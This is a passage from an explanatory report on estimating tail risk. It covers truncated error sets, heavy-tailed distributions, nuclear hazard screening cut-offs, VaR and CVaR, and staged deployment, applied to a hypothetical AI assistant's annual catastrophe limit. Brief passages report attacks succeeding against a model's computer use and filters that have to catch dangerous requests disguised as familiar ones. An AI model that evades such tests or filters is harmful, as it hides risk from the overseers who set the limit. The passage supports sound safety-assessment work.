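Liu and colleagues cut off the tail a second time when they cap their safety margin. The margin grows with every missed camera reading, and without a cap the controller might have no acceptable plan left. They set the cap so that the error exceeds it with no more than a chosen probability. They acknowledge that this limits the risk at each step but gives up a joint guarantee for the whole plan, so the risks can add up across steps.

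Engineers can fix this by choosing the set for the whole mission and including the probability of leaving it in the final claim. Even then, the set covers only errors they modelled. Kamath and colleagues admit their ellipsoids can't handle a hazard the lander detects at the last minute, so they add a separate method that keeps a backup landing site within reach for as long as possible. In their example, a lander that committed to one site from the start could no longer reach the other after 21 seconds, while one that delayed the choice could still reach both. The assistant's operator could similarly keep an older model ready to replace the current one, although that would not undo an answer already given.

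### Tails that are assumed to be thin

An analyst can also underestimate tail risk by assuming a distribution whose tail is too thin. The usual choice is the bell curve, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation and keeps its shape when independent errors are added together. The next table compares it with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which looks similar but has much heavier tails. Both have the same standard deviation, and the table gives the chance of exceeding each distance in one direction.

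| Distance from the mean | Bell curve | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 0.69% |
| 4 standard deviations | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 standard deviations | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

At two standard deviations, the bell curve gives a slightly higher risk than the heavy-tailed curve, so an analyst who checks it there will find nothing wrong. At four, it understates the risk by a factor of about a hundred, and at six by a factor of almost a million. The mistake may not show up in the data. If the heavy-tailed curve is the true one, there is a 73% chance that 100 observations will include none beyond four standard deviations in the dangerous direction. Reviewers should be suspicious of any tiny probability calculated from only a mean and a standard deviation, and should ask how many observations lie near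 the limit.

Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, tested several ways of constructing a set that should contain a system's error 95% of the time. They ran 100,000 simulations of each system and counted how often the error was inside the set. These are the results at the worst moment of each test.

| How they drew the set | Weight on a spring | Rocket landing |
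|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 89.4% | 63.6% |
| Sampled trajectories, no assumed shape | 94.8% | 64.1% |
| Sub-Gaussian bound | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Bound from variances and correlations only | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Thin tails are probably not the main reason for the 63.6%. To imitate gusts near the ground, Ao and colleagues made the noise seven times larger below a certain height, while the bell-curve method assumed the same noise throughout. The sampling method, which assumed no particular shape, did almost as badly because it learned from flights with different control commands. The weight on a spring is a fairer test of the tails. Its noise came from a mixture of distributions, some with heavy tails, and the bell-curve set missed 10.6% of errors instead of 5%.

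The repair that Ao and colleagues propose is to assume only that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails shrink at least as fast as those of some bell curve, which may be wider than the one that fits the data. If that wider curve has standard deviation σ, the chance that the error exceeds the following distance in one direction is at most q:

σ × √(2 ln(1/q))

For a q of 5%, the distance is 2.4σ, compared with 1.6σ for an exact bell curve. For a q of one in a billion, it is 6.4σ compared with 6.0σ. The extra caution therefore adds little to the distance at very low probabilities, provided that σ is large enough.

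Getting σ right is the difficult part. Ao and colleagues estimated it from 5,000 samples, which may not include a disturbance large enough to show that σ should be higher. They also had to cap the size of the Student t and Laplace noise in their tests, because these heavy-tailed distributions don't otherwise meet the definition. A reviewer would have to ask whether real disturbances have such a maximum.

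They also compared controllers that used these sets, with a limit of 5% on violations at any moment. In 100 runs with Student t noise on the spring, violations reached 10% under the bell-curve controller and 5% under the sub-Gaussian one. The sub-Gaussian controller did about 24% worse than the bell-curve one on a measure of how closely the weight reached its target. A controller that used only variances and correlations had no violations but did twice as badly as the bell-curve one on that measure. In the rocket landing, the bell-curve controller broke a limit in at most 1% of runs at any moment, since an error outside the set doesn't always cause a violation.

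### Faults and hazards below the cut-off

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of damage to a reactor's core by listing the combinations of faults that could cause it, calculating how often each would occur, and adding the results. The list grows quickly as larger combinations are included. For one reactor's shutdown system, *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) counts 468 combinations of up to four faults, 85,788 of up to five and 1,184,652 of up to six.

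Engineers therefore drop combinations below a cut-off. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020) describes RiskSpectrum, a program licensed at more than 60% of the world's nuclear plants. It can handle tens of thousands of possible faults, but it needs a cut-off to run fast. The paper defends the practice as long as the effect of the dropped combinations stays within acceptable bounds.

*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) used a cut-off of 10⁻¹² a year to compare an analogue shutdown system with a digital replacement. Switching to the digital system reduced the number of combinations from 3,590 to 3,474. The missing 116 were still possible but had become too rare to count. Even if all of them were just below the cut-off, they would add only 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year to a total of about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the type of accident studied, so leaving them out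 is harmless. But 640,000 combinations just below the cut-off would double the total, and models of this kind can contain that many. Most would be far below the cut-off, but the analyst has to show this.

One way to check whether the cut-off left out too much is to lower it tenfold several times and see whether the total stops growing. This works only if the calculated frequencies are right. If five valves each fail with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an analyst who treats them as independent gets 10⁻¹⁵ for all five failing and drops the combination. If a maintenance error could disable all five at once with a probability of 10⁻⁸, the true risk is ten million times higher. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the standard calculation cannot account for a related dependence, between a reactor's protections and the events they protect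 against. For example, a flood that cuts off a plant's power may also disable its backup generators. They also argue that the calculation's assumptions bias the result downwards.

Engineers also screen out whole hazards, such as meteorites. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) describes the American cut-offs. At older plants, analysts can drop an external hazard if it would damage the core less than once in a million years. They can also drop one that occurs less than once in 100,000 years and has less than a 10% chance of damaging the core when it does. For newer plants, which have a much lower risk from internal faults, regulators expect a stricter cut-off of about once in 100 million years.

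The last column of this table shows how many hazards just below the cut-off would together equal the plant's total risk of core damage. For older plants, the total is 10⁻⁴ a year, the limit American guidance sets for certain voluntary changes. For the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, the total is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

| Plant | Cut-off for one hazard | Dropped hazards that would equal the total |
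|---|---|---|
| Older plant | 10⁻⁶ a year | 100 |
| AP1000 with the old cut-off | 10⁻⁶ a year | about 2 |
| AP1000 with the stricter cut-off | 10⁻⁸ a year | 220 |

Fiely and colleagues work for Westinghouse and want a looser rule for newer plants. Their simple estimate for meteorites is 6 × 10⁻⁸ a year, which passes the old cut-off but fails the new one, although meteorites are no more common at a new plant. They argue that refining such estimates takes a lot of work and doesn't measurably protect the public. They suggest a cut-off of 1% of the risk from all hazards, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year for the AP1000. They also suggest excluding disasters so destructive that the reactor would hardly add to the harm. This second idea makes sense for a giant meteorite, but it would not help the assistant's operator with a pandemic, because the assistant would have helped cause the pandemic.

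A stronger point concerns the quality of the data. In about 400 years of records, no solar flare has exceeded the observed maximum, so one estimate of the frequency is 0.5/400, or about one in 800 years. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/400, six times as high. A hazard can pass or fail the screen depending on which figure the analyst uses.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) found this weakness in several countries. With a few exceptions, the guidance it reviewed ignored uncertainty when screening hazards, and many documents gave a cut-off without explaining why. Suppose the best estimate for a flood that would damage the core is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, with a 5% chance that the true figure is at least ten times higher. The best estimate is below a cut-off of 10⁻⁶, so the flood would be screened out. But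 if the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, a common choice, the mean frequency is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the cut-off.

The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi to a combination of external hazards that "far exceeded the expectations" of the operator and the regulator. An earthquake knocked out the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. When a hazard is larger than anyone expects, its estimated frequency is wrong before it is compared with any cut-off, so a stricter cut-off may not help. Screening hazards one at a time can also miss the harm that two of them do together.

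The assistant's operator could use up its whole limit in this way. Suppose it lists thousands of ways to misuse the assistant and drops those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If it drops 1,000 scenarios, their probabilities could add up to 1%. The NRC treats screening and simplification as forms of completeness uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the analysis leaves out, and in its guidance it asks how the final decision should take this into account. The operator could account for it by publishing the number of scenarios it dropped and an upper bound on their combined probability.

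### Truncation in AI evaluations

Several routine choices in AI testing truncate the tail, though testers seldom use that word. One is to test each prompt once. A prompt that draws a dangerous answer one time in 1,000 passes a single test 99.9% of the time. If 10,000 people then send it, about ten will get a dangerous answer. Some testers also make the model choose its most likely next word every time so that others can reproduce the result. This discards all but one of the answers the model could give. Angell and colleagues showed how many harmful answers this can hide in Llama-3.1-8B.

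Testing many prompts once each is a sensible way to estimate an average failure rate, provided that the prompts are a random sample of real traffic and the sampling settings match those in real use. But it shows very little about any one prompt. At 95% confidence, one clean answer rules out only failure rates above 95% for that prompt, while 10,000 clean answers rule out rates above 0.03%. Testers should report how many answers they drew from each prompt and which sampling settings they used.

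Averaging over a benchmark hides where the failures are. In tests of Claude Opus 5's computer use, all the successful attacks came from a single scenario. Even a scenario with no failures needs an upper limit on its attack success rate. At 95% confidence, one that resisted 200 attempts could still have a rate of up to 1.5%, nearly three times the 0.54% average in those tests.

Testers also discard results, often for good reasons, such as when a run crashes or the grading software returns no verdict. Suppose the operator runs 10,000 tests, discards 20 and finds no failures in the rest. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If all 20 discarded runs were failures, the limit is 29 in 10,000. The operator should report both limits, because long or unusual answers may be more likely to be dangerous and also more likely to get no verdict from the grading software.

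Outliers matter especially in importance sampling. If the altered model has learned only one of two ways to fail, as Yang and colleagues warned, most estimates are too low and an occasional one is enormous. An analyst who discards the enormous estimate as an error will be left with estimates that agree closely but are too low. A reviewer should ask for the estimate with and without any results the analyst removed.

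The largest cuts come before any testing, when developers decide which hazards to consider. California's SB 53 counts only foreseeable risks as catastrophic, and the unique enablement framework covers only threats that somebody can simulate. Both restrictions are defensible, since nobody can test for a danger that nobody has imagined. But a developer can also call a hazard unforeseeable because it would be awkward to study. Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case in 2026 and found that it concentrated on harm that required stealth, although the CrowdStrike failure had shown that enormous damage can happen without it. Reviewers should check what phrases such as "credible threat", "intended use" and "out of scope" exclude, and who decided to exclude it.

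The operator can estimate the risk from unknown hazards only indirectly, by checking how complete its past hazard lists were. If 4 of its last 20 serious incidents were of kinds it hadn't listed beforehand, its lists covered about 80% of them. If the hazards on its current list add up to a 0.8% annual risk of catastrophe, a rough correction for the missing hazards would raise the total to 1%, the operator's whole limit. This assumes that catastrophes are as easy to foresee as less severe incidents, which is probably optimistic.

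### When a cut is harmless

Truncation often allows a calculation that would otherwise be impossible, and engineers can sometimes prove that it does no harm. In *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014) study an extreme version that replaces a random disturbance with its average when comparing costs. If costs grow with the square of the error, randomness adds the same amount to the expected cost of every option, so the best option stays the same. Physical limits, such as a maximum temperature, can invalidate this result, so Chuang et al. calculate where it still holds. For a building with heated floors, it held throughout the normal operating range.

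Even there, the average is only useful for choosing a setting. The calculated cost is still too low because it leaves out what randomness adds. For the assistant, the average wouldn't even help in choosing between options, because the average number of catastrophes per query is so close to zero that every option would look safe.

When nobody can prove that the cut changes nothing, the analyst can still add back the probability of whatever it removed:

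total risk ≤ risk inside the set + probability of leaving the set

This holds no matter how badly the system behaves outside the set, because it counts everything there as a failure. It is enough for the operator's 1% limit, which concerns the probability of any catastrophe, but not for a limit on expected deaths, which also depends on how bad the excluded outcomes are.

The probability of leaving the set has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption behind the cut. If an analyst assumes a bell curve and uses it to calculate that only one error in a billion lies outside the set, that figure is no more reliable than the curve. The probability also has to cover the whole exposure and every cut in the argument. If the operator leaves out 0.4% of risk a year by bounding the set, 0.4% by dropping scenarios and 0.4% by discarding test results, each omission looks acceptable, but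 together they exceed the limit.

Suppose the operator can prove that the assistant is safe on all but one query in a million. That leaves 365,000 queries a year uncovered, and counting all of them as catastrophes would make the proof useless. The operator could instead test those queries separately. To keep the chance of a catastrophe from them within 1% a year, the assistant may fail on no more than about one in 36 million of them. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take about 110 million tests without a failure. That is feasible, but only if the operator can collect a fair sample of such unusual queries.

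A better option is to build the cut-off into the system by making the assistant refuse every query outside the set. This is easy when the boundary is a maximum length or a list of supported languages. It is much harder when the boundary separates familiar requests from dangerous new ones, because the filter also has to recognise requests that someone has disguised as familiar.

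## Measuring how bad the excluded outcomes are

An operator who adds back the probability of the excluded outcomes knows how often a catastrophe might happen, but not how many people it would harm. Suppose two water-treatment systems each release contaminated water once in 1,000 uses, harming everyone they supply. The first supplies a hamlet of ten people and the second a city of a million. Both satisfy a chance constraint of 0.1%, but the first harms an average of 0.01 people per use and the second an average of 1,000.

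A chance constraint misses this difference because it counts only whether an outcome violates the constraint. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) plans the path of a robot arm around a box on a moving conveyor belt. The planner simulates many movements of the box, scores a path 1 for each simulation in which the arm violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and limits the average score. A light touch and a violent collision both score 1. The researchers intend the method for settings where violations are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

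### Value at risk and the average beyond it

A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on value at risk (VaR). The 95% VaR is the smallest number that the loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Suppose the loss measures how far a car has crossed a boundary and is negative while the car is on the safe side. Requiring at least a 95% chance of staying on the safe side is then the same as requiring a 95% VaR of zero or less. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, use this equivalence and point out that VaR does not measure how severe the losses beyond it are. If the worst 5% of outcomes became ten times worse, the 95% VaR could stay the same.

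Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of causing no loss, a 7% chance of causing a loss of 10, and a 3% chance of causing a loss of 100. For q = 5%, the worst cases are the 3% with a loss of 100 and another 2% with a loss of 10, so the CVaR is (3 × 100 + 2 × 10)/5 = 64.

Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that gives the same answer without sorting the outcomes first:

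CVaR = the minimum over z of [z + E(max(X − z, 0))/q]

Here X is the loss, E is the average, and z is a trial threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0 gives 74, a threshold of 10 gives 64, and a threshold of 100 gives 100. The lowest result, 64, is the CVaR, and the threshold that produces it, 10, is the VaR. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses this property to control the highest-loss outputs of a generative model. If the worst loss rises from 100 to 1,000, the VaR stays at 10 but the CVaR rises to 604.

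Many papers describe CVaR more simply as the average of all losses at or above the VaR. Chang and colleagues use this description, as does *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a survey of these measures by Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024). The description is correct when losses vary continuously. In the example they don't, so the description would average over the worst 10% of cases instead of the worst 5% and give 37.

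A plan that meets a CVaR limit also meets the matching chance constraint. The average of the worst 5% of losses can't be lower than the mildest of them, which is the VaR. If the average is zero or less, the VaR must be too, so the chance of crossing the boundary is at most 5%. The reverse isn't true, which is why Brudermüller and colleagues call CVaR constraints more conservative. Planners often accept the extra caution because the formula turns a hard optimization problem into a smooth one, which is also convex if the loss is convex in the plan.

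CVaR averages over the worst cases, so trips that stay clear of pedestrians can offset trips that hit them, even though avoiding one pedestrian doesn't make up for hitting another. For example, a car that crosses the boundary by one metre in 1% of cases can still meet a CVaR limit of zero over the worst 5% if it stays 25 cm clear in the other 4%.

The assistant's operator could apply CVaR to the worst 1% of years. Suppose one version of the assistant has a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe that kills 500,000 people. Another has a 0.99% chance of one that kills 100,000 and a 0.01% chance of one that kills all eight billion people. Both versions meet the 1% limit, but the average death toll in the worst 1% of years is 500,000 for the first and about 80 million for the second. Nearly all of the second figure comes from the 0.01% chance, which is the probability the operator is least able to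 estimate.

### Why VaR fails when risks add up

In 1999, Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions for a measure of risk they called coherent. If one loss is never greater than another, its risk must not be greater either. Adding a fixed amount to every loss must add the same amount to the risk, and doubling every loss must double the risk. The risk of two things together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a condition called subadditivity. CVaR meets all four conditions, but Akella and colleagues note that VaR fails subadditivity.

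An example with two loans shows the failure. Each loan has an independent 4% chance of losing 100. Since each has a 96% chance of losing nothing, its 95% VaR is 0. But the chance that at least one loan defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the 95% VaR of the pair is 100.

| | 95% VaR | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One loan | 0 | 80 |
| Two loans, adding the separate figures | 0 | 160 |
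| Two loans, calculated together | 100 | 103.2 |

A bank that checked each loan separately against a VaR limit would approve both and then exceed the limit.

A limit on each query can fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant's failure rate is 10⁻¹² per query and failures are independent. The 99% VaR of a single query is zero catastrophes, so the sum of these VaRs over a year of 3.65 × 10¹¹ queries is also zero. But the chance of at least one catastrophe during the year is 31%, and the 99% VaR for the year is two catastrophes.

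CVaR avoids this mistake, though adding up the CVaRs of individual queries can greatly overestimate the CVaR for the year. The average over the worst 1% of cases for one query is 10⁻¹⁰ catastrophes, which adds up to 36.5 over the year. The worst 1% of years would average about 2.7. Operators should therefore calculate CVaR for the whole year directly when they can.

### What banks changed

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, used to base the capital that banks hold against market losses on 99% VaR. In May 2012 it proposed moving to expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, because that measure better captures "tail risk", according to the law firm CMS's summary of the proposal, *BIS* (2012). The committee consulted again in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) and published the new standard in January 2016. FindKnowDo's *Basel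 Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk* quotes the committee's reason for the change, a "more prudent capture" of tail risk when markets are under severe stress.

The new measure, 97.5% expected shortfall, averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For losses that follow a bell curve, it is almost the same as 99% VaR, at 2.34 standard deviations compared with 2.33. For the heavy-tailed Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, it is 11% higher, at 2.91 compared with 2.62. The change therefore mainly affects banks whose worst losses are larger than a bell curve would predict.

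One objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to back-test, which is when regulators compare a bank's forecasts with what happened. Checking VaR only requires counting the days when losses exceeded the forecast, which for 99% VaR should be two or three out of 250 trading days a year. Checking expected shortfall also requires comparing the size of the losses, and only about six days a year fall in the worst 2.5%. *In-depth introduction*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reported that regulators wanted to keep back-testing based on VaR even while replacing VaR itself, which some found odd. A bank could pass such a test and still underestimate how much it would lose on its worst days.

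Another objection is that the average of a few extreme losses is hard to estimate. Suppose a bank's six worst days in a year cost $2, $2, $3, $3, $4 and $10 million, an average of $4 million. If the worst day had cost $40 million, the average would be $9 million. The third-worst day, which roughly corresponds to 99% VaR, would still be $3 million. Expected shortfall should reflect the larger loss, but this means a single day can more than double the estimate.

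### Robots underground and on the road

Akella and colleagues see CVaR as a compromise between planning for the average and planning for the worst case. A rescue robot that plans for the average may take a dangerous route, while one that plans for the worst case may find no route through the rubble.

The paper describes robots that explored tunnels, caves and a mock earthquake site in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The software divided the ground into a grid and estimated the danger of crossing each cell, allowing for errors in the robot's sensors and position. It then calculated the CVaR of each cell and planned a route from the resulting map. In simulations, a robot took longer but safer routes when it considered only the worst few outcomes than when it considered the average. Engineers could also make a robot less cautious when it was stuck. That may be sensible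 for a robot with no other way out, but if an AI developer relaxed its risk limit whenever the limit blocked a release, the limit would never prevent one.

In a method by Chang and colleagues, a self-driving car normally relies on a simpler safety filter that can relax its constraint slightly. When a monitor counts too many recent steps with too little safety margin, it switches the car to a stricter filter based on CVaR. In the hardest of their simulations, the car could locate a pedestrian only to within about 5 metres, and it avoided a collision in 94–96% of 300 trials. This result counts only whether a collision happened, so it doesn't show whether the remaining collisions were less severe.

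### Training language models on their worst answers

Developers often use reinforcement learning to make models safer, giving each answer a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes limiting the expected cost as the prevalent approach in safe reinforcement learning. This limit applies to the average, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones.

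Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare a model's whole range of costs with that of a reference model. They sort both models' costs from lowest to highest, measure the improvement at each point, and require the total improvement to reach a set level. By weighting the points differently, they can focus on the average, a single point (VaR) or everything above a point (CVaR). They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and measured the share of safe answers in three runs of each.

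| Safety training | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| None beyond learning to follow instructions | 55% |
| Limit on expected cost | 93% |
| Weights based on VaR | 88%, varying widely between runs |
| Weights based on CVaR | 97% |

The CVaR version had a lower cost in the tail than the version with a limit on expected cost, but a higher average cost and less helpful answers. The cost model that guided the training also judged these results. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts with a different judge, the CVaR version gave the less harmful answer 29% of the time and the more harmful one 25% of the time, and the rest were ties. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

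Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that lets users choose the fraction of worst answers to guard against. They compared it with separate models, each trained for one fraction using the method from *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). The results for two of the separate models, on two tasks where higher scores are better, show the effect of focusing on the tail.

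| Answers the training concentrated on | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive film reviews, worst 20% | Positive film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Focusing on the worst answers greatly improved them in both tasks. Across the worst 80% of answers, it also improved harmlessness but made film reviews less positive, though the film review scores varied a lot between runs. The adjustable model scored 8.54 for harmlessness on the worst 20%, about the same as the best separate model. All these models had only about 70 million parameters.

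This training would be hard to apply to the assistant's catastrophes. The smallest tail in the table is the worst 10%, which for the assistant would be 100 million answers a day. Liu and colleagues also take the worst answers to each prompt and then average over prompts, so the few prompts that may account for most of the assistant's risk get no extra weight.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and filters its answers. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated up to 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B. They used a sample of rated answers to choose a cut-off on an automatic toxicity score that would keep the CVaR of the released answers below a target with 95% confidence. For convenience, they used a second toxicity model in place of human raters. All versions of their method met the targets on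 new prompts, whether CVaR covered the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of cases.

With a stricter target, the model has to generate more answers before one passes the filter. That number can grow without limit as the target approaches zero, unless the model may refuse to answer. The guarantee also holds only for prompts like those in the sample. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the cut-off over time, and tests the method on answers in which extreme toxicity becomes more common.

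### Limits of CVaR

CVaR can only average bad outcomes that an analyst has observed or modelled, and testers may never see the assistant's worst answers. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that CVaR estimates "collapse in low-violation regimes", where a safe system should be. It instead bounds the tail using the mean and variance of the cost, which are estimated from every trial. This works when costs vary from trial to trial, but it would help little with the assistant because nearly every test would have a cost of zero.

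Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) try to make the unobserved tail easier to forecast in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They found that the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tested on toxic prompts from real users. Training on the worst cases may lower the highest risks without making them easier to predict, so Schwarzer and Niekum train the model to reduce the forecast's error. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group for making the forecast and a large one for checking it, then adjust the model so that the forecast is closer to what they observe in the large group. Training is only allowed to lower the risk of individual prompts, so it can't improve the forecast by making the model more dangerous.

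In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly to lower it. In a simple maze with rare traps, the error fell 14-fold. An operator would still need to check that a model trained to look predictable on one set of prompts was predictable on others.

For some heavy-tailed losses, CVaR is infinite. If the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to 1/x², CVaR is twice the VaR. If it falls in proportion to 1/x^1.1, CVaR is eleven times the VaR, and if it falls in proportion to 1/x or more slowly, CVaR is infinite. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases in their definition. Data may not reveal the problem, because the average of any sample is finite. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so their average is always finite, but it may depend mostly on that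 limit.

CVaR also adds little when every catastrophe is equally bad. If a catastrophe always kills L people and its annual probability p is below q, the CVaR is pL/q. For a catastrophe that kills 500,000 people, limiting the average toll in the worst 1% of years to 50,000 means limiting p to 0.1%. The operator could do the same by reducing R from 1% to 0.1%.

### Planning for the worst plausible distribution

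All of these calculations assume that the analyst knows the probabilities. A distributionally robust constraint instead has to hold for every distribution in a chosen set. Such constraints are closely related to CVaR because CVaR is a coherent risk measure, and every coherent risk measure equals the highest average loss over some set of distributions (Sopasakis, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2019, *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control*).

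For the CVaR of the worst 5%, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 20. In the earlier example, the worst member of the set raises the probability of losing 100 from 3% to 60% and assigns the remaining 40% to losing 10. The average loss is again 64. A CVaR limit therefore also protects against some errors in the probabilities. But it offers no protection against an outcome that the analyst left out, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero.

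Other sets allow probability to move to outcomes that the analyst has never seen, as long as they are close enough to observed ones. Akella and colleagues describe several controllers that use such sets. The analyst has to decide how close the outcomes must be, which is difficult when the system is a car and harder when it is an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

Errors in probability estimates can also build up over time. Sopasakis and colleagues give an example in which a loss of 100 occurs only if a disturbance happens at all four steps. The chance of the loss is 0.16% if the disturbance has a 20% probability at each step, but 0.39% if the true probability is 25%. An analyst who allows for probabilities to rise by a quarter, but only once at the end, gets a worst case of 0.2%, which is too low. Allowing the same increase at every step gives the correct 0.39%. But over 20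 steps, this allowance could multiply a probability by 87.

A larger set of distributions makes the plan more cautious. The car's 316-metre margin earlier came from guarding against every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. Finding the worst case can also take a lot of computation. One way is to check every corner of the set, but Sopasakis and colleagues counted 252 corners for ten equally likely outcomes and 51,480 for 15, and listing the corners for 13 outcomes took 3.7 hours. They propose a way to solve the problem without listing them.

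The assistant's operator could use a very simple set, defined by how many times higher than its estimate the annual risk could be. If the operator can't rule out a risk ten times its estimate, it has to bring the estimate down to 0.1% to keep the worst case within 1%. If it can't rule out a risk a thousand times its estimate, the estimate has to be 0.001%. The calculation gives a worst case for whichever set the operator chooses, so the operator has to justify the set's size with evidence.

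## Revising the limit as deployment grows

Suppose the operator launches the assistant at a million queries a day, with good evidence that its failure rate per query is no higher than 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴. The annual risk of a catastrophe is then at most 1 in 100,000. At a billion queries a day, the same failure rate raises that maximum to 1%, which is the operator's limit, and at ten billion it raises it to nearly 10%. The launch calculation no longer describes the risk, even though the assistant is no more likely to fail on any given query.

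### What should reopen the case

When traffic grows, only the exposure n changes, so the operator can correct for the growth with one multiplication. Other changes affect the failure rate itself or the evidence for it, and usually require new tests.

| Change | What goes out of date | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More traffic | the exposure | ten times the queries brings ten times the risk |
| New model version | the failure rate and every test of the old version | training for better code weakens refusals |
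| New tools or permissions | the failure rate and the harm one failure can do | the assistant can now order laboratory supplies |
| New user population | the mix of queries | anonymous access attracts skilled attackers |
| A failure | the claim itself | an event that the claim made almost impossible |

A single catastrophic failure can overturn a safety case. Suppose an operator was 95% confident in its safety claim at launch, and expected a catastrophic failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per query if the claim was false. At a million queries a day, the probability of a catastrophic failure in the first year is 1 in 100,000 if the claim is true and 31% if it is false. If one happens that year, the operator's probability that the claim is false should rise from 5% to more than 99.9%.

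### Buying evidence with a staged release

In a staged release, the operator starts with little traffic and adds more while the record stays clean, so each stage provides evidence for the next. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that confidence in airliner software grows this way. One type of airliner may make 100 million to a billion flights, but flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Those tests can't support a prediction about the type's whole life, but they can support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. The record from those months then supports a prediction about the next six, with a larger fleet.

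Strigini (2025) gives an example of how much an early record can matter. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but 10% have a probability of 10⁻², the risk on a new model's first flight is about 10⁻³, nearly all of it from the bad models. A bad model would almost certainly have an accident within 1,000 flights, so after 1,000 safe ones the risk on the next flight falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The same record would do little to rule out an accident probability of 10⁻⁴, because a model with that probability has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 flights without an accident.

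In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how fast a fleet of self-driving vehicles may grow, given its record of safe operation. In the simplest version, the analyst states only the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. The worst case is then a failure rate low enough to fit the clean record but high enough to cause failures later.

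Let k be the amount of future operation divided by the amount of past operation, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have produced the clean record. The chance of a failure in the future operation is then:

(1 − P) × x × (1 − xᵏ) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

The analyst uses whichever x makes this largest. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, the worst x is about 0.7, and the result is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.83/0.97, or 6%. A clean year supports 94% confidence that the next five years at the same scale will also be clean. That is far better than the even odds of one more clean year that someone with only the record could claim, but the improvement comes from P. For 95% confidence in the same amount of operation again, the analyst must start with a P of 0.82. For a hundred times that amount, P must be almost 0.95, and the record adds hardly anything.

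This confidence covers a shorter period when the fleet is growing. After one clean year, the same k of 5 covers the next five years for a constant fleet, but only the next 1.45 years if the number of vehicles has risen steadily from zero. Bishop and colleagues calculate that doubling production after five years shortens the period covered from 7.2 years to 5.8.

The assistant's operator accepts a 1% risk a year instead of 6%, so traffic must grow much more slowly. With P at 0.9, k falls to about 0.29, so next year's traffic can be at most 29% of the queries the assistant has already answered without a failure. After a billion tests without a failure, the operator could launch at about 800,000 queries a day but would need about 28 years to reach a billion a day. An operator who accepted 6% a year would reach that volume in the fourth year. An operator who could justify a P of 0.99 would not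 need a record of failure-free queries.

### When a clean record stops counting

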